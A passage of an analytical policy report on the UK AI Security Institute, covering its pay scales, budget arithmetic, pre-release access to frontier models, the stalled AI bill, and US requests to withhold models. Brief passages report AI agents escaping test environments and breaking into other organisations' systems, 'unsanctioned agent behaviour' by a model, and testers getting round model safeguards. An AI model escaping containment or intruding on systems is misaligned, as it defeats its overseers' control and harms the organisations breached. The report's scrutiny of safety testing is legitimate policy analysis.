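| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 (April 2025) | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 (April 2025) | £74,605 | £70,395 |

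Base salaries rose, and the allowance fell by the same amount. At Level 7 the base rose by £5,835, from £68,770 to £74,605, while the allowance fell from £76,230 to £70,395. A new recruit in August 2026 would therefore be paid no more than one hired sixteen months earlier, although prices had risen. The employer's pension contribution would be about £1,690 a year higher, because it is 28.97 per cent of the base salary and excludes the allowance. These are advertised rates, and existing staff may have had rises by moving up a level.

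Such adjustments cannot close the pay gap with industry. The New York Times reported that staff other than senior leaders could earn up to £145,000, or about $195,000, and that many had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. The institute instead tries to attract staff with early access to unreleased models, freedom from commercial pressure and a chance to influence government. In its August advert, it also promised applicants that they would work with the prime minister's AI adviser. Leung gave up that adviser role the following month.

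The institute's managers were worried about this before the move. In July 2026 they advertised for an *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* to lead work on pay and retention, which they called "top priorities" for the director and the chief technology officer. The recruit would also help with complicated pay cases and "non-standard reward approaches". Beaumont and Leung had both left their posts by October. The pay and reward job paid £44,620, well below the lowest advertised technical salary, because it was an ordinary civil service job without the technical allowance.

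The advert is good evidence that keeping staff was hard, though it doesn't show how many were leaving. It also suggests that pay rules constrain the institute more than its budget does. If 100 technical staff all earned the Level 7 rate, their pay and pension contributions would come to about £16.7 million a year, excluding employers' taxes and the cost of senior leaders and other staff. Most technical staff earn less than that rate, but even this overestimate of their pay and pensions is only about a quarter of the £66 million the institute received in 2025–26.

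### Adding up the budget

| Amount | When it became public | Period covered | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 million | April 2023 | None stated | The original taskforce, including infrastructure and procurement |
| £66 million | April 2025 | 2025–26 | One year of the institute's work |
| £240 million | June 2025 | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Four years of the institute's work, at £60 million a year |
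| £360 million | May 2026, in the press | None stated | Described as government money behind the institute |
| £120 million | October 2026 | None stated | Additional investment in the institute |

The £66 million was allocated for one financial year, which in British government runs from April to March. DSIT (2025) announced it in April 2025, and it made up less than half of one per cent of a £13.9 billion research and development budget. Two months later, the chancellor's Spending Review gave the institute £240 million out of the £2 billion for Clifford's AI action plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review* (2025).

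In October 2025, DSIT (2025) published its research plans up to March 2030, which clarified that the £240 million would be spread over four years from April 2026, at £60 million a year. An opinion piece in Mint in September 2026 treated the £240 million as money the institute received in 2025, and listed a budget of about £66 million a year separately. Adding a continuing £66 million a year to the £240 million counts most of the money twice.

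The plan also cut annual funding by about 9 per cent, from £66 million to £60 million, and would then keep it at that cash amount for four years while costs rose. DSIT nevertheless described the money as enough "to maintain current operations". In mid-2026 the institute was still advertising £66 million per financial year, although the plan for that year was already £60 million.

Ministers had accepted Clifford's recommendation to support and grow the institute, but this plan supported it without growing it. By contrast, annual funding for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which Clifford chaired, was due to rise from £184 million to £400 million by 2029–30. A budget set for four years still gave the institute more certainty than it had at the start of 2025. But DSIT warned that its figures were a guide, and that it could move money between years or away from work that was not delivering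 results.

Neither of the 2025 budget documents gives the amount for 2024–25, so they cannot show whether Labour kept to the Conservatives' conditional promise to maintain that amount for the rest of the decade.

The £360 million in the New York Times report is the hardest figure to explain. The documented money from April 2025 to March 2030 comes to £66 million + £240 million = £306 million. Subtracting that from £360 million leaves £54 million for everything before April 2025, which is possible but unconfirmed. Adding the original £100 million to the £306 million gives £406 million, which is too much. It must be a coincidence that the £240 million and the £120 million announced in October 2026 add up to exactly £360 million, because the newspaper published its figure five months before the £120 million was announced. The £360 million is best left out of any comparison between years because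 the report doesn't state the period it covers.

The new £120 million was the first clear increase in the institute's funding since the Spending Review. The government announced it on 24 October 2026, four days before Burnham's autumn Budget, in a package that also included £100 million for a laboratory to detect biological threats. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the package with growing alarm about cyber attacks. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world had taken websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

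The effect of the extra money depends on how quickly the institute can spend it. If it were spread evenly over the four years to March 2030, the annual budget would rise by £30 million to £90 million. If it started in April 2027 and lasted three years, the annual budget would be £100 million, two-thirds more than planned. Other sums associated with the institute are not directly comparable with this budget. The £27 million for its alignment grants includes contributions from outside partners, and the £1.5 billion of computing it advertises is the cost of public machines that its researchers have priority access to.

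## How did the institute keep its access to companies' models?

A developer decides who sees a model before its release, and no British law requires it to include the government. The institute cannot gain access by spending more, so it has depended on companies' promises from the start.

The first promise of access came in June 2023, when Rishi Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research on evaluation and safety, according to DailyAI's *UK Secures Access to Models from OpenAI, DeepMind, and Anthropic* (2023). In September Ian Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report that the companies had committed to "deep model access". At the Bletchley summit in November, Sunak said that the companies there, including OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, had granted "privileged access". He expected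 the institute to be ready to assess the next generation of models before their release in 2024. UKTN (2023) reported that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. Labour said the same day that it would make such tests compulsory.

"Early", "deep" and "privileged" access are different things. A company could give the institute a model a week before release without explaining how it works, or explain it fully a month after release. Ministers never published terms specifying what the companies had agreed to, so it was later hard to tell whether any company had broken its agreement.

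In 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the institute any model before release, and that only London-based Google DeepMind had. The AI Safety Newsletter, which summarised the report, noted that Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available model, without giving the institute time to test it. "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement," said Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. Nick Clegg of Meta, a former British deputy prime minister, objected to companies "jumping through hoops" in every country and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

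Politico may have missed some tests, because it relied partly on unnamed people and companies usually keep such tests confidential. The one early test that the chancellor mentioned in March fits Politico's account if the model was Google DeepMind's. By June Anthropic had changed its approach and let the institute test a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute shared its results with its American counterpart.

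### What counts as access

The simplest form of access is using the same product as any customer. The institute needs no permission for this, but it can begin testing only after a model is released, as it did for its first published results.

With an early version, researchers can report problems while the developer still has time to fix them. But an early version may differ from the finished product. When the British and American institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, the version they received had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. The researchers adapted their tests to compensate. Even so, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, a version better suited to using tools might have scored higher on many of them. (NIST is the American standards agency, to which the US institute belonged.)

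Some developers let testers turn a model's safeguards down or off, as Google DeepMind has done for some outside groups. Otherwise, a tester who sees only refusals cannot tell whether the model is unable to do a dangerous task or has only been trained to refuse it.

The institute's researchers do not learn how developers train and build the leading models, according to the New York Times report in The Indian Express, but they have learned more about the protective systems around the models. In *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, Whittaker refers to "deep system access" that developers gave British and American testers in 2025 for work on safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI both described that work as voluntary.

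### Which models did it see before release?

The institute keeps many of its results private, so the table can include only cases that companies, officials or journalists have made public.

| Date | Model | Prime minister | What is known about access |
|---|---|---|---|
| By March 2024 | One unnamed model | Sunak | Tested before release |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Sunak | Near-final version tested before release |
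| 22 October 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Starmer | Tested before release, jointly with the American institute |
| 5 December 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | Starmer | Tested before release, jointly with the American institute |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Starmer | Not shared before release |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Starmer | Findings published six days after the announcement |
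| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Starmer | Tested before release |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Burnham | Withheld |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Burnham | Tested before release |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (OpenAI) | Burnham | Reportedly withheld; the companies did not confirm it |
| By 12 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Burnham | Tests under way |

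The institute kept testing models during the long gap between o1 and Mythos Preview in the public record. It had evaluated 16 models by November 2024 and over 30 by December 2025, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), so the pace was about the same in the second year as in the first. The total includes open models, and the institute will not have seen all of the others before release.

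The two joint tests of late 2024 are the best-documented cases. In each, the company gave both institutes access to the model for a limited period. The institutes ran separate but complementary tests and shared their findings with the company before it released the model. For Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they compared the model with earlier ones in biology, cyber-security and software development, and also tested its safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* calls the findings preliminary because time and resources were limited. Anthropic confirmed the exercise in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*.

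The 2024 election caused no visible break in the institute's access. The institute tested the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the Conservative government, and Anthropic released the model during the campaign. About four months later, under Labour, Anthropic sent the institute the upgraded version. Labour had meanwhile promised to make companies' commitments binding, but Anthropic and OpenAI still cooperated.

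The clearest lapse under Starmer came in March 2025, eight months after he took office, when Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro without first giving it to the institute. Time magazine established this in August 2025, although the company said it did share the model with the institute. A month later, *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported that campaigners thought Google DeepMind was failing to meet its public commitments, while OpenAI and Anthropic were building closer relationships with testers.

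The companies had changed places since Politico's report, when Google DeepMind was cooperating and Anthropic was not. The only change of prime minister between the two reports came in July 2024, and it did not disrupt the institute's dealings with Anthropic or OpenAI. A company's plans for a particular release seem to have mattered more than who was prime minister.

The effect of the second handover is harder to judge. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute six weeks after Andy Burnham became prime minister and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, though it had also missed Claude 3's in 2024. But OpenAI let the institute test Astra at almost the same time, and the American restrictions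 that best explain Anthropic's decision had begun in June, while Starmer was still in office.

### What the companies have agreed to

Britain's agreement with Anthropic dates from 14 February 2025, the day Peter Kyle renamed the institute. The government's Sovereign AI unit, whose purpose is economic, arranged the agreement. The government said in its press release that the two sides would share insights on using AI in public services and would use AI to pursue scientific breakthroughs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would "continue to work closely" with the institute to research and evaluate AI capabilities. He did not specify a model, a minimum testing period or a level of access.

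OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with Britain in July 2025, and Google DeepMind signed one in December. OpenAI's memorandum covers computing infrastructure and the use of AI in public services, and includes a plan to share more technical information with the institute. Google DeepMind also made a research agreement directly with the institute, under which it shares models and data for joint work on safety. Of the three agreements, this one is the most specific about what researchers receive. A company could still supply a model for a joint study and release its next one before the government had tested it.

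None of these documents is legally binding. They let each company choose which models to share, when, in what version and for how long, and they set no penalty for refusing. Hersey noted that no rulebook required developers to share models. Anthropic may have disappointed the institute by withholding Mythos 5.1, but it does not appear to have broken any published commitment.

The agreements are still somewhat useful to the institute. They give its staff named contacts and a standing reason to ask for the next model, and a company that has publicly praised the partnership will find a refusal more awkward to explain. They also connect testing with business. Anthropic wanted government agencies to use Claude, its AI assistant, and Amodei's statement discussed this before it discussed the institute.

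### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it, because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, according to the New York Times. Its researchers published their findings six days after the announcement. They had probably started earlier, since six days is very little time to design, run and write up such tests.

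The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described the model as a step up from earlier ones in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. Ministers used the result in an open letter to business leaders the week after Anthropic's announcement, writing that the institute had found Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. They also cited the institute's estimate that the abilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously.

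The British government gained an early warning that it could pass on to companies with networks to defend. Without access, ministers would have had to rely on Anthropic's own account of a model that almost nobody else could examine. Anthropic benefited too, because a government team had now confirmed that the model's abilities were unusual. The company had said publicly that the model was too dangerous to release, which sceptics could easily take for advertising.

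The speed of publication did not damage the relationship. In June Anthropic gave the institute both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with stronger safeguards, before releasing them. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to both, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Another minister had gone further in May, telling Parliament that the institute was one of the only laboratories in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, as Westminster Brief records. Engaging with a company does not necessarily mean testing its models, a difference that matters in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

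### When Washington asked companies to wait

By the time of the Lords debate, the two new models were unavailable even to paying customers. The US government had barred foreign nationals from using them after officials found a way round their safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew its most advanced models worldwide for several weeks. The institute had already tested them, but the episode showed that the US government could cut off access regardless of what Anthropic and the institute had arranged.

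In August the Cabinet Office ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of reporting by the Financial Times. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for American organisations only. Some British officials suspected that Anthropic had left the institute out at the US government's request, but they had no proof.

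Henry de Zoete, the institute's new director, played down the loss in a letter to Liam Byrne, the chair of the Business and Trade Committee. In a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, he wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He pointed out that the institute had tested Astra before its release. He added that the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. This was a narrower aim than testing every important model. It is reasonable if the institute can tell in advance which models will bring such jumps, but Anthropic was presenting Mythos 5.1 as its most advanced work in cyber-security and the life sciences, two of the institute's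 main subjects.

The suspicion about Washington was well founded. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the companies were American and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A British official confirmed the report the next day. The British tests of Astra do not necessarily contradict it, because American testers could have finished with that model first.

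Burnham was in New York that week, telling the United Nations that the institute should play a leading role in AI safety. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that British officials insisted the two governments were working closely together. Even if they were, a review by American officials could still have deprived the institute of the weeks when its advice is most useful, because a developer can fix a fault more easily before millions of people have the model.

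On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that the institute could test the latest models. He credited weeks of talks with the US government and the companies, including a gathering that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* cites a Telegraph report that Narayan himself lobbied for the change. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes Narayan as speaking of working to "retain access", whereas Bloomberg called the change a reversal of American policy.

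The only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The White House request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so access to Argon is weak evidence that those two companies had resumed sharing. Narayan was confident that the institute would be able to test the latest generation of models, but he said that a country that relies on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

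### Why do companies let the institute in?

Ministers credit the institute's technical reputation. The minister in the Lords said it had early access because it was "very well respected by developers", and there is some evidence for this. In the joint tests of 2024, the British team used 47 cyber-security challenges, 32 of them privately developed, while the American team used 40 that anybody could download. Private tests are more useful to a developer because the answers cannot have been in the model's training data. But skill cannot explain why Anthropic gave no access to Claude 3 in March 2024 but gave access to its successor by June, since the institute was much the same organisation three months later.

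The usefulness of the institute's findings is a better explanation for its continued access, because it gives companies a reason to come back. Xander Davies told the New York Times that developers report back after trying to fix the problems his red team finds. "They actually strengthen their system with us," he said. Narayan likewise said in CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, in December 2025, that government researchers work with developers to find and fix weaknesses before the systems are widely used. A company would otherwise have to find the faults itself or learn of them from an attacker.

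Personal ties probably helped at the beginning. Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving would have known whom to call at their old companies and what to ask for. Anthropic's ties to British politics have since become particularly close. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* records that Sunak became a senior adviser to the company. The committee that vets former ministers' jobs saw no suggestion that he had made decisions in office in the hope of getting the post. Matt Clifford also went to Anthropic. Yet Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1, so personal ties cannot be what decides access.

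Security clearance matters because a test may show that a model could help somebody make a weapon, and a developer will want that result to go only to people who can keep it secret and know what to do with it. The British institute works with the intelligence agencies and published none of its biology findings from either joint test in 2024. But British clearance carries limited weight with the US government. The June restrictions applied to foreign nationals in general, and the September request delayed access for Britain, one of America's closest intelligence partners.

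The institute's lack of power may have helped it keep its access. A company that opens its models to the institute risks, at worst, an embarrassing report, rather than the fine or ban a regulator could impose. This is an inference, since companies have little reason to say so publicly, but their conduct fits it. According to a peer in the June debate, the institute found ways round the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before launch, and Anthropic released the models anyway. The minister did not dispute this. Cooperating had taken some of Anthropic's staff time but had not delayed the release.

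The evidence suggests that the institute kept its access because it gave companies useful findings at low risk. Its staff's skill made the findings useful, and their security clearance made the findings safe to share. This worked under both Sunak and Starmer because neither election results nor ministers' priorities changed what a developer gained from a test. But it has never been enough to outweigh a request from the developer's own government.

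### Does the institute depend too much on those it examines?

The peer who raised Fable 5 concluded more broadly that voluntary cooperation was "wholly insufficient" for models this capable. Companies can withdraw access they give voluntarily, so the institute's researchers might soften a criticism, delay publishing it or avoid asking for information that a company would rather keep. Outsiders would find this very hard to detect because so many results stay private. Companies can also influence a test without applying pressure, by supplying a model late or unfinished.

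The institute's defenders reply first that the alternative is self-assessment by companies. Hogarth argued in 2023 that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, or companies would be "marking their own homework". Sunak repeated the phrase to the New York Times in 2026. This is a good argument for having the institute, but it is not a rebuttal to the peer, who wanted a stronger institute, not a return to self-assessment. Testing by the institute is only a partial improvement on self-assessment if companies can decline to submit their models.

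Another reply is that testing helps the public even when a company ignores the result. The minister told peers that the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise businesses and regulators, using the findings on Mythos, and that basic precautions would make many of the new capabilities less effective. The minister also said that each industry's regulators were best placed to manage its risks. Such advice helps a bank or hospital that can strengthen its defences, but it is less useful against dangerous biological knowledge, because people cannot protect themselves from a disease by updating software.

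The institute's published record better supports its defenders. Its staff told the New York Times that they had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested, including those of Anthropic and Google. In the summer of 2026, after Anthropic had admitted that its agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, the institute published an account of what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5. It would have left that to others if it had been anxious to please the companies. Soon afterwards, Anthropic withheld its next Mythos model from every organisation outside the United States, including the institute. The White House's request is a much simpler explanation for this than a wish to punish the institute.

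There is little sign that the institute has stayed silent in exchange for access, though private results make it impossible to be sure. Its dependence on the companies is clearer from what it cannot examine. Its researchers did not see Claude 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Mythos 5.1 before their release, and they still do not learn how the leading models are trained. Compulsory testing, which Labour promised in opposition, would solve only part of this problem. Under such a law, Anthropic would have had to choose in September 2026 between complying with it and following a request from the White House, and it could have avoided the choice by not offering the model in Britain.

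## Why does the institute still have no basis in law?

In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then the shadow technology secretary, said a Labour government would scrap the voluntary testing arrangement and legally require AI companies to give the government their test results. Labour won the July 2024 election on a promise of binding rules, but by December 2026 it had passed no such law.

Ministers were vague from the start. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the government's planned laws, they promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*. Kyle was more definite nine days later, in a written statement published by UK Parliament. He said the law would put requirements on a small number of developers and place the institute on a statutory footing. It would deal with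 "the AI systems of tomorrow and not today" and create no new rules for businesses that only used AI.

Kyle promised duties for companies and a permanent legal existence for the institute. Parliament could pass either without the other.

### What happened to the bill?

The government never held the consultation that Kyle had promised "shortly". In its reply to the Commons science committee on the governance of AI, it agreed that AI needed its own legislation and that a statutory footing would strengthen the institute. According to Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI*, it again promised to consult "shortly". There was also talk of a draft bill by the end of 2024, but ministers did not publish one.

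In 2025 ministers widened the planned bill and delayed it further. In June, Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare* reported that they had first intended a narrow bill requiring companies to submit their models to the institute for testing, but had postponed it to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill in the next parliamentary session that would also cover copyright. This would have tied the institute's legal status to a dispute ministers were already having with the House of Lords and musicians such as Elton John over whether developers could train models on protected work.

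Kyle left the department in September 2025 without publishing even a consultation, as City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* noted. A month later, Transformer's *Britain’s new AI minister actually ‘gets’ AI* still described an AI bill as forthcoming.

Kanishka Narayan, the new AI minister, then stopped presenting the law as necessary. In February 2026 he said he had seen "no reason to suggest that its institutional design requires reform", though he would keep the question under review, according to the transcript of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). The second King's Speech followed on 13 May. Ministers had announced more than 35 bills and draft bills in advance in the UK government's *King's Speech to build a stronger and fairer Britain*, but Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) found no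 dedicated AI bill among them. The closest measure was a plan for "sandboxes", in which businesses can test new products under controlled conditions. A week later Narayan told the Commons that the government was ensuring "robust regulation at the point of use", as Westminster Brief records. That approach puts the main legal burden on whoever deploys an AI system, whereas Kyle had meant to put it on the developer.

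The change of prime minister did not revive the bill. In October Narayan said, "We will legislate wherever necessary," and announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The amendments would help the authorities identify and review serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that even the duty to report incidents might fall only on operators of essential services that had been attacked.

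At the end of November Burnham acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). But the only legislation 10 Downing Street announced that day was the cyber bill. Burnham asked the AI companies to be transparent but announced no law requiring it.

The only reported reason for the delay is that ministers chose to stay in line with the Trump administration to avoid discouraging investment. That fits the postponement in 2025, but it cannot explain why Kyle did not consult in the summer of 2024, almost six months before Trump took office. By 2026 ministers had another reason for the delay. Narayan said openly that the institute was getting access to models without a law. Its success under the voluntary system had made Labour's promise look less urgent.

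### What could a law do?

An Act could fix the institute's remit by listing its functions, but the protection would depend on the wording. Kyle promised in his statement "a permanent remit to enhance the safety of AI over the longer term". Under an Act worded that broadly, he could still have dropped research on bias in February 2025. If the Act had named unequal treatment as a subject, he would have needed Parliament to amend it first. With a detailed list, however, the institute might need new legislation before it could study an unforeseen danger.

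An Act could make the institute independent by setting it up as a separate legal body with its own board, a fixed-term director and the right to publish without a minister's agreement. It could instead give permanent duties to a team of civil servants inside a department, whose minister would still control what they published. Kyle did not say in his statement which he intended. The difference matters to the institute, which published its warning letter to Burnham in November 2026 because he asked it to.

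Proposals for compulsory access have differed in what companies would have to hand over. Kyle's proposal of February 2024 covered test results, so companies could still have chosen which tests to run. The narrow bill reported in 2025 would have made them hand over the models. Such a law would have to specify which version the company must supply, how long the institute could test it and whether the developer must switch off its safeguards. Otherwise a company could comply by supplying an unfinished model two days before release. Neither proposal, as reported, would have let the institute stop a release.

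A law would help least with funding. Parliament approves government spending every year, and a minister legally required to keep the institute open could still cut it to a handful of staff. An Act could impose a levy on developers, as Ofcom charges fees to the companies it regulates, but the institute would then depend on those companies for money as well as for access to their models. The institute has also secured substantial funding without legal protection, including the additional £120 million that The Straits Times reported in October 2026.

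### The case for legislating

Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, put the case to Narayan on 8 July 2026, twelve days before Burnham took office. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), he argued that Britain relied on "the good graces of the Americans". He was wrong to claim that the institute was not testing the companies' models, but he had better evidence that its tests were incomplete. The institute could not verify the effectiveness of the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it had only interim results for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing period was short. Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models and offered to send the committee more detail.

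A law could help by setting a minimum testing period. Under the voluntary system, the institute has to accept whatever time a company offers, even when the model is the most capable it has tested.

Maynard also quoted a government report on AI in 2030, to which the institute had contributed, that warned of "serious, potentially even existential harms" if governments did not intervene. Narayan answered that this was one of several scenarios and was unlikely, but that he took it very seriously because the harm would be so great. His answer makes it harder to defend a system in which a developer can decline to take part. In February Baroness Chakrabarti had made a similar point by comparing AI with medicines, which need approval before sale. Narayan thought AI was more like the internet, and that the institute's testing before release, combined with regulators' enforcement afterwards, was an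 appropriate starting position.

Two parliamentary committees disagreed with him that autumn. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, published in September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI law and a single regulator. It objected that existing regulators could not test a model before its release or block a release they considered too dangerous. According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, the new regulator would set codes of practice and impose sanctions.

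The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further in its report *Guardrails for Growth*, asking for a bill in the next session. Developers had told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but it found that each developer applied its own safety threshold and judged its own compliance. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists the powers the committee wanted a regulator to have, including pausing dangerous training and prohibiting deployment.

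Both committees wanted to give the new powers to a regulator, and the business committee specified that it should be separate from the institute. Under its plan, ministers would decide what risks society should accept, the institute would supply the evidence and the regulator would enforce the rules. The institute would then not have to punish companies whose cooperation it needs, although a company might still share less if it knew the regulator would read the results. Parliament could create this regulator and give it access to models while leaving the institute as an ordinary part of the Cabinet Office.

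OpenAI also wants mandatory safety requirements and independent assessments for the biggest developers. TechRadar's *British lawmakers are finally getting serious about AI regulation* points out that rich companies can absorb the cost of such rules more easily than their smaller rivals. Even so, OpenAI's position is evidence that not every developer would see a law as hostile. In YouGov polling reported by City AM, about three-quarters of people supported statutory powers for the institute, but the question was too general to show whether they would still support them if it meant losing early access to American models.

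Other parliamentarians have focused on banning the most dangerous systems. In September 2026 Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, introduced a bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it. Its definition, quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), covers systems that could seriously damage national security by overriding or evading human authorities. The bill was due for debate on 13 November, but according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, it was unlikely to get much further without government support.

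### The case for staying flexible

Narayan told Maynard that Britain's access came from "capability, not statute". As far as he knew, no country outside the United States got access to models before release through a legal requirement. Britain was the only other country able to test the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. He did not rule out legislation, but wanted its supporters to show that it would produce a better result. He also argued that stopping American models would achieve little while capable Chinese models, which British law could not reach, were spreading freely. He concluded that Britain had to make its companies and public services more resilient.

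Narayan's argument looked weaker by the end of September, after Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 and the White House asked companies to delay sharing new models. He had himself described Britain's access as "very tenuous".

But Mythos 5.1 is also a poor example for supporters of compulsory access, because a law that applied to models released in Britain would not have covered it. Parliament could write a law covering models developed anywhere in the world, but British officials could do little to enforce it in California.

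A legal duty would work better on a company with staff and property in Britain. Narayan told the human rights committee in February that many of the teams behind Google's Gemini models worked at Google DeepMind in King's Cross, London. Such a duty might well have made the company share Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release, even if it would have had no effect on Mythos 5.1.

Businesses worry more about the cost. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, Carla Baker of the cyber-security company Palo Alto Networks warned against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness". The opinion article in Computer Weekly called innovation versus regulation a false choice, and noted that nearly a hundred jurisdictions had copied Britain's sandbox for financial technology. The comparison is weak because a sandbox attracts companies by making it easier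 to try things, while compulsory testing adds to their work. Kyle's original answer, that the duties would apply to only a few developers, was better, but those few include the companies from which ministers most want investment.

Companies might also respond to a law by doing only what it required. Some now give testers versions of their models with the safeguards turned down, or technical information that a statute might not mention. A well-written Act could set a minimum and leave room for companies to agree to more, but it could not make a reluctant company cooperate beyond that minimum.

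All these objections concern the duties on companies. They have little force against the other half of Kyle's promise, since an Act that only made the institute permanent would demand nothing of Anthropic and give Washington little to object to. Ministers let that half lapse too. The best remaining argument for leaving the institute without a statute is that it can change quickly, which is useful in a fast-moving field, but this also lets ministers change it for worse reasons.

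### Would a statute have mattered in July 2026?

Burnham abolished the institute's department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office without asking Parliament. After the announcement, peers asked the government an urgent question about it (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*). The table compares this and earlier decisions that ministers made on their own authority with what an Act might have prevented.

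| Ministers' decision | Would a statute have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Moving the institute to the Cabinet Office, July 2026 | Probably not |
| Putting its staff and accounts under another department, July 2026 | Only if the Act had made it a separate body with its own employees |
| Changing its name, February 2025 | Probably, if the name was in the Act |
| Excluding bias from its work, February 2025 | Only if the Act had listed bias among its subjects |
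| Planning a lower annual budget, June 2025 | No |
| Closing it, which no minister has attempted | Yes, until Parliament repealed or amended the Act |

Burnham changed which department oversees Ofcom in the same reorganisation, even though Ofcom has a basis in law. But Ofcom employs its own staff, so they did not have to join a new department. If the institute had been set up in the same way, its researchers would have avoided some of the administrative upheaval, but they would still have answered to new ministers.

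A statute would have mattered much more if Burnham had wanted to close the institute or merge it with the AI Taskforce (2026), the strategy unit he created that month. Without one, he could have done either as quickly as he moved it. Under a statute, a government with a Commons majority could still have closed or merged the institute, but ministers would have had to defend the decision in Parliament first.

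## Which features explain the continuity, and why did the American counterpart fare differently?

The institute still existed in December 2026, after an election, a change of name and the abolition of its department. Eight features of the institute or its circumstances could explain why it lasted.

| Possible explanation | How it would protect the institute | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
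| Permanent civil service posts | Staff keep their jobs when ministers leave, so work carries on unless someone stops it | Ministers abolishing other bodies staffed by permanent officials |
| Multi-year money | A new minister inherits a budget and has to decide to cut it | Survival at a time when no such budget existed |
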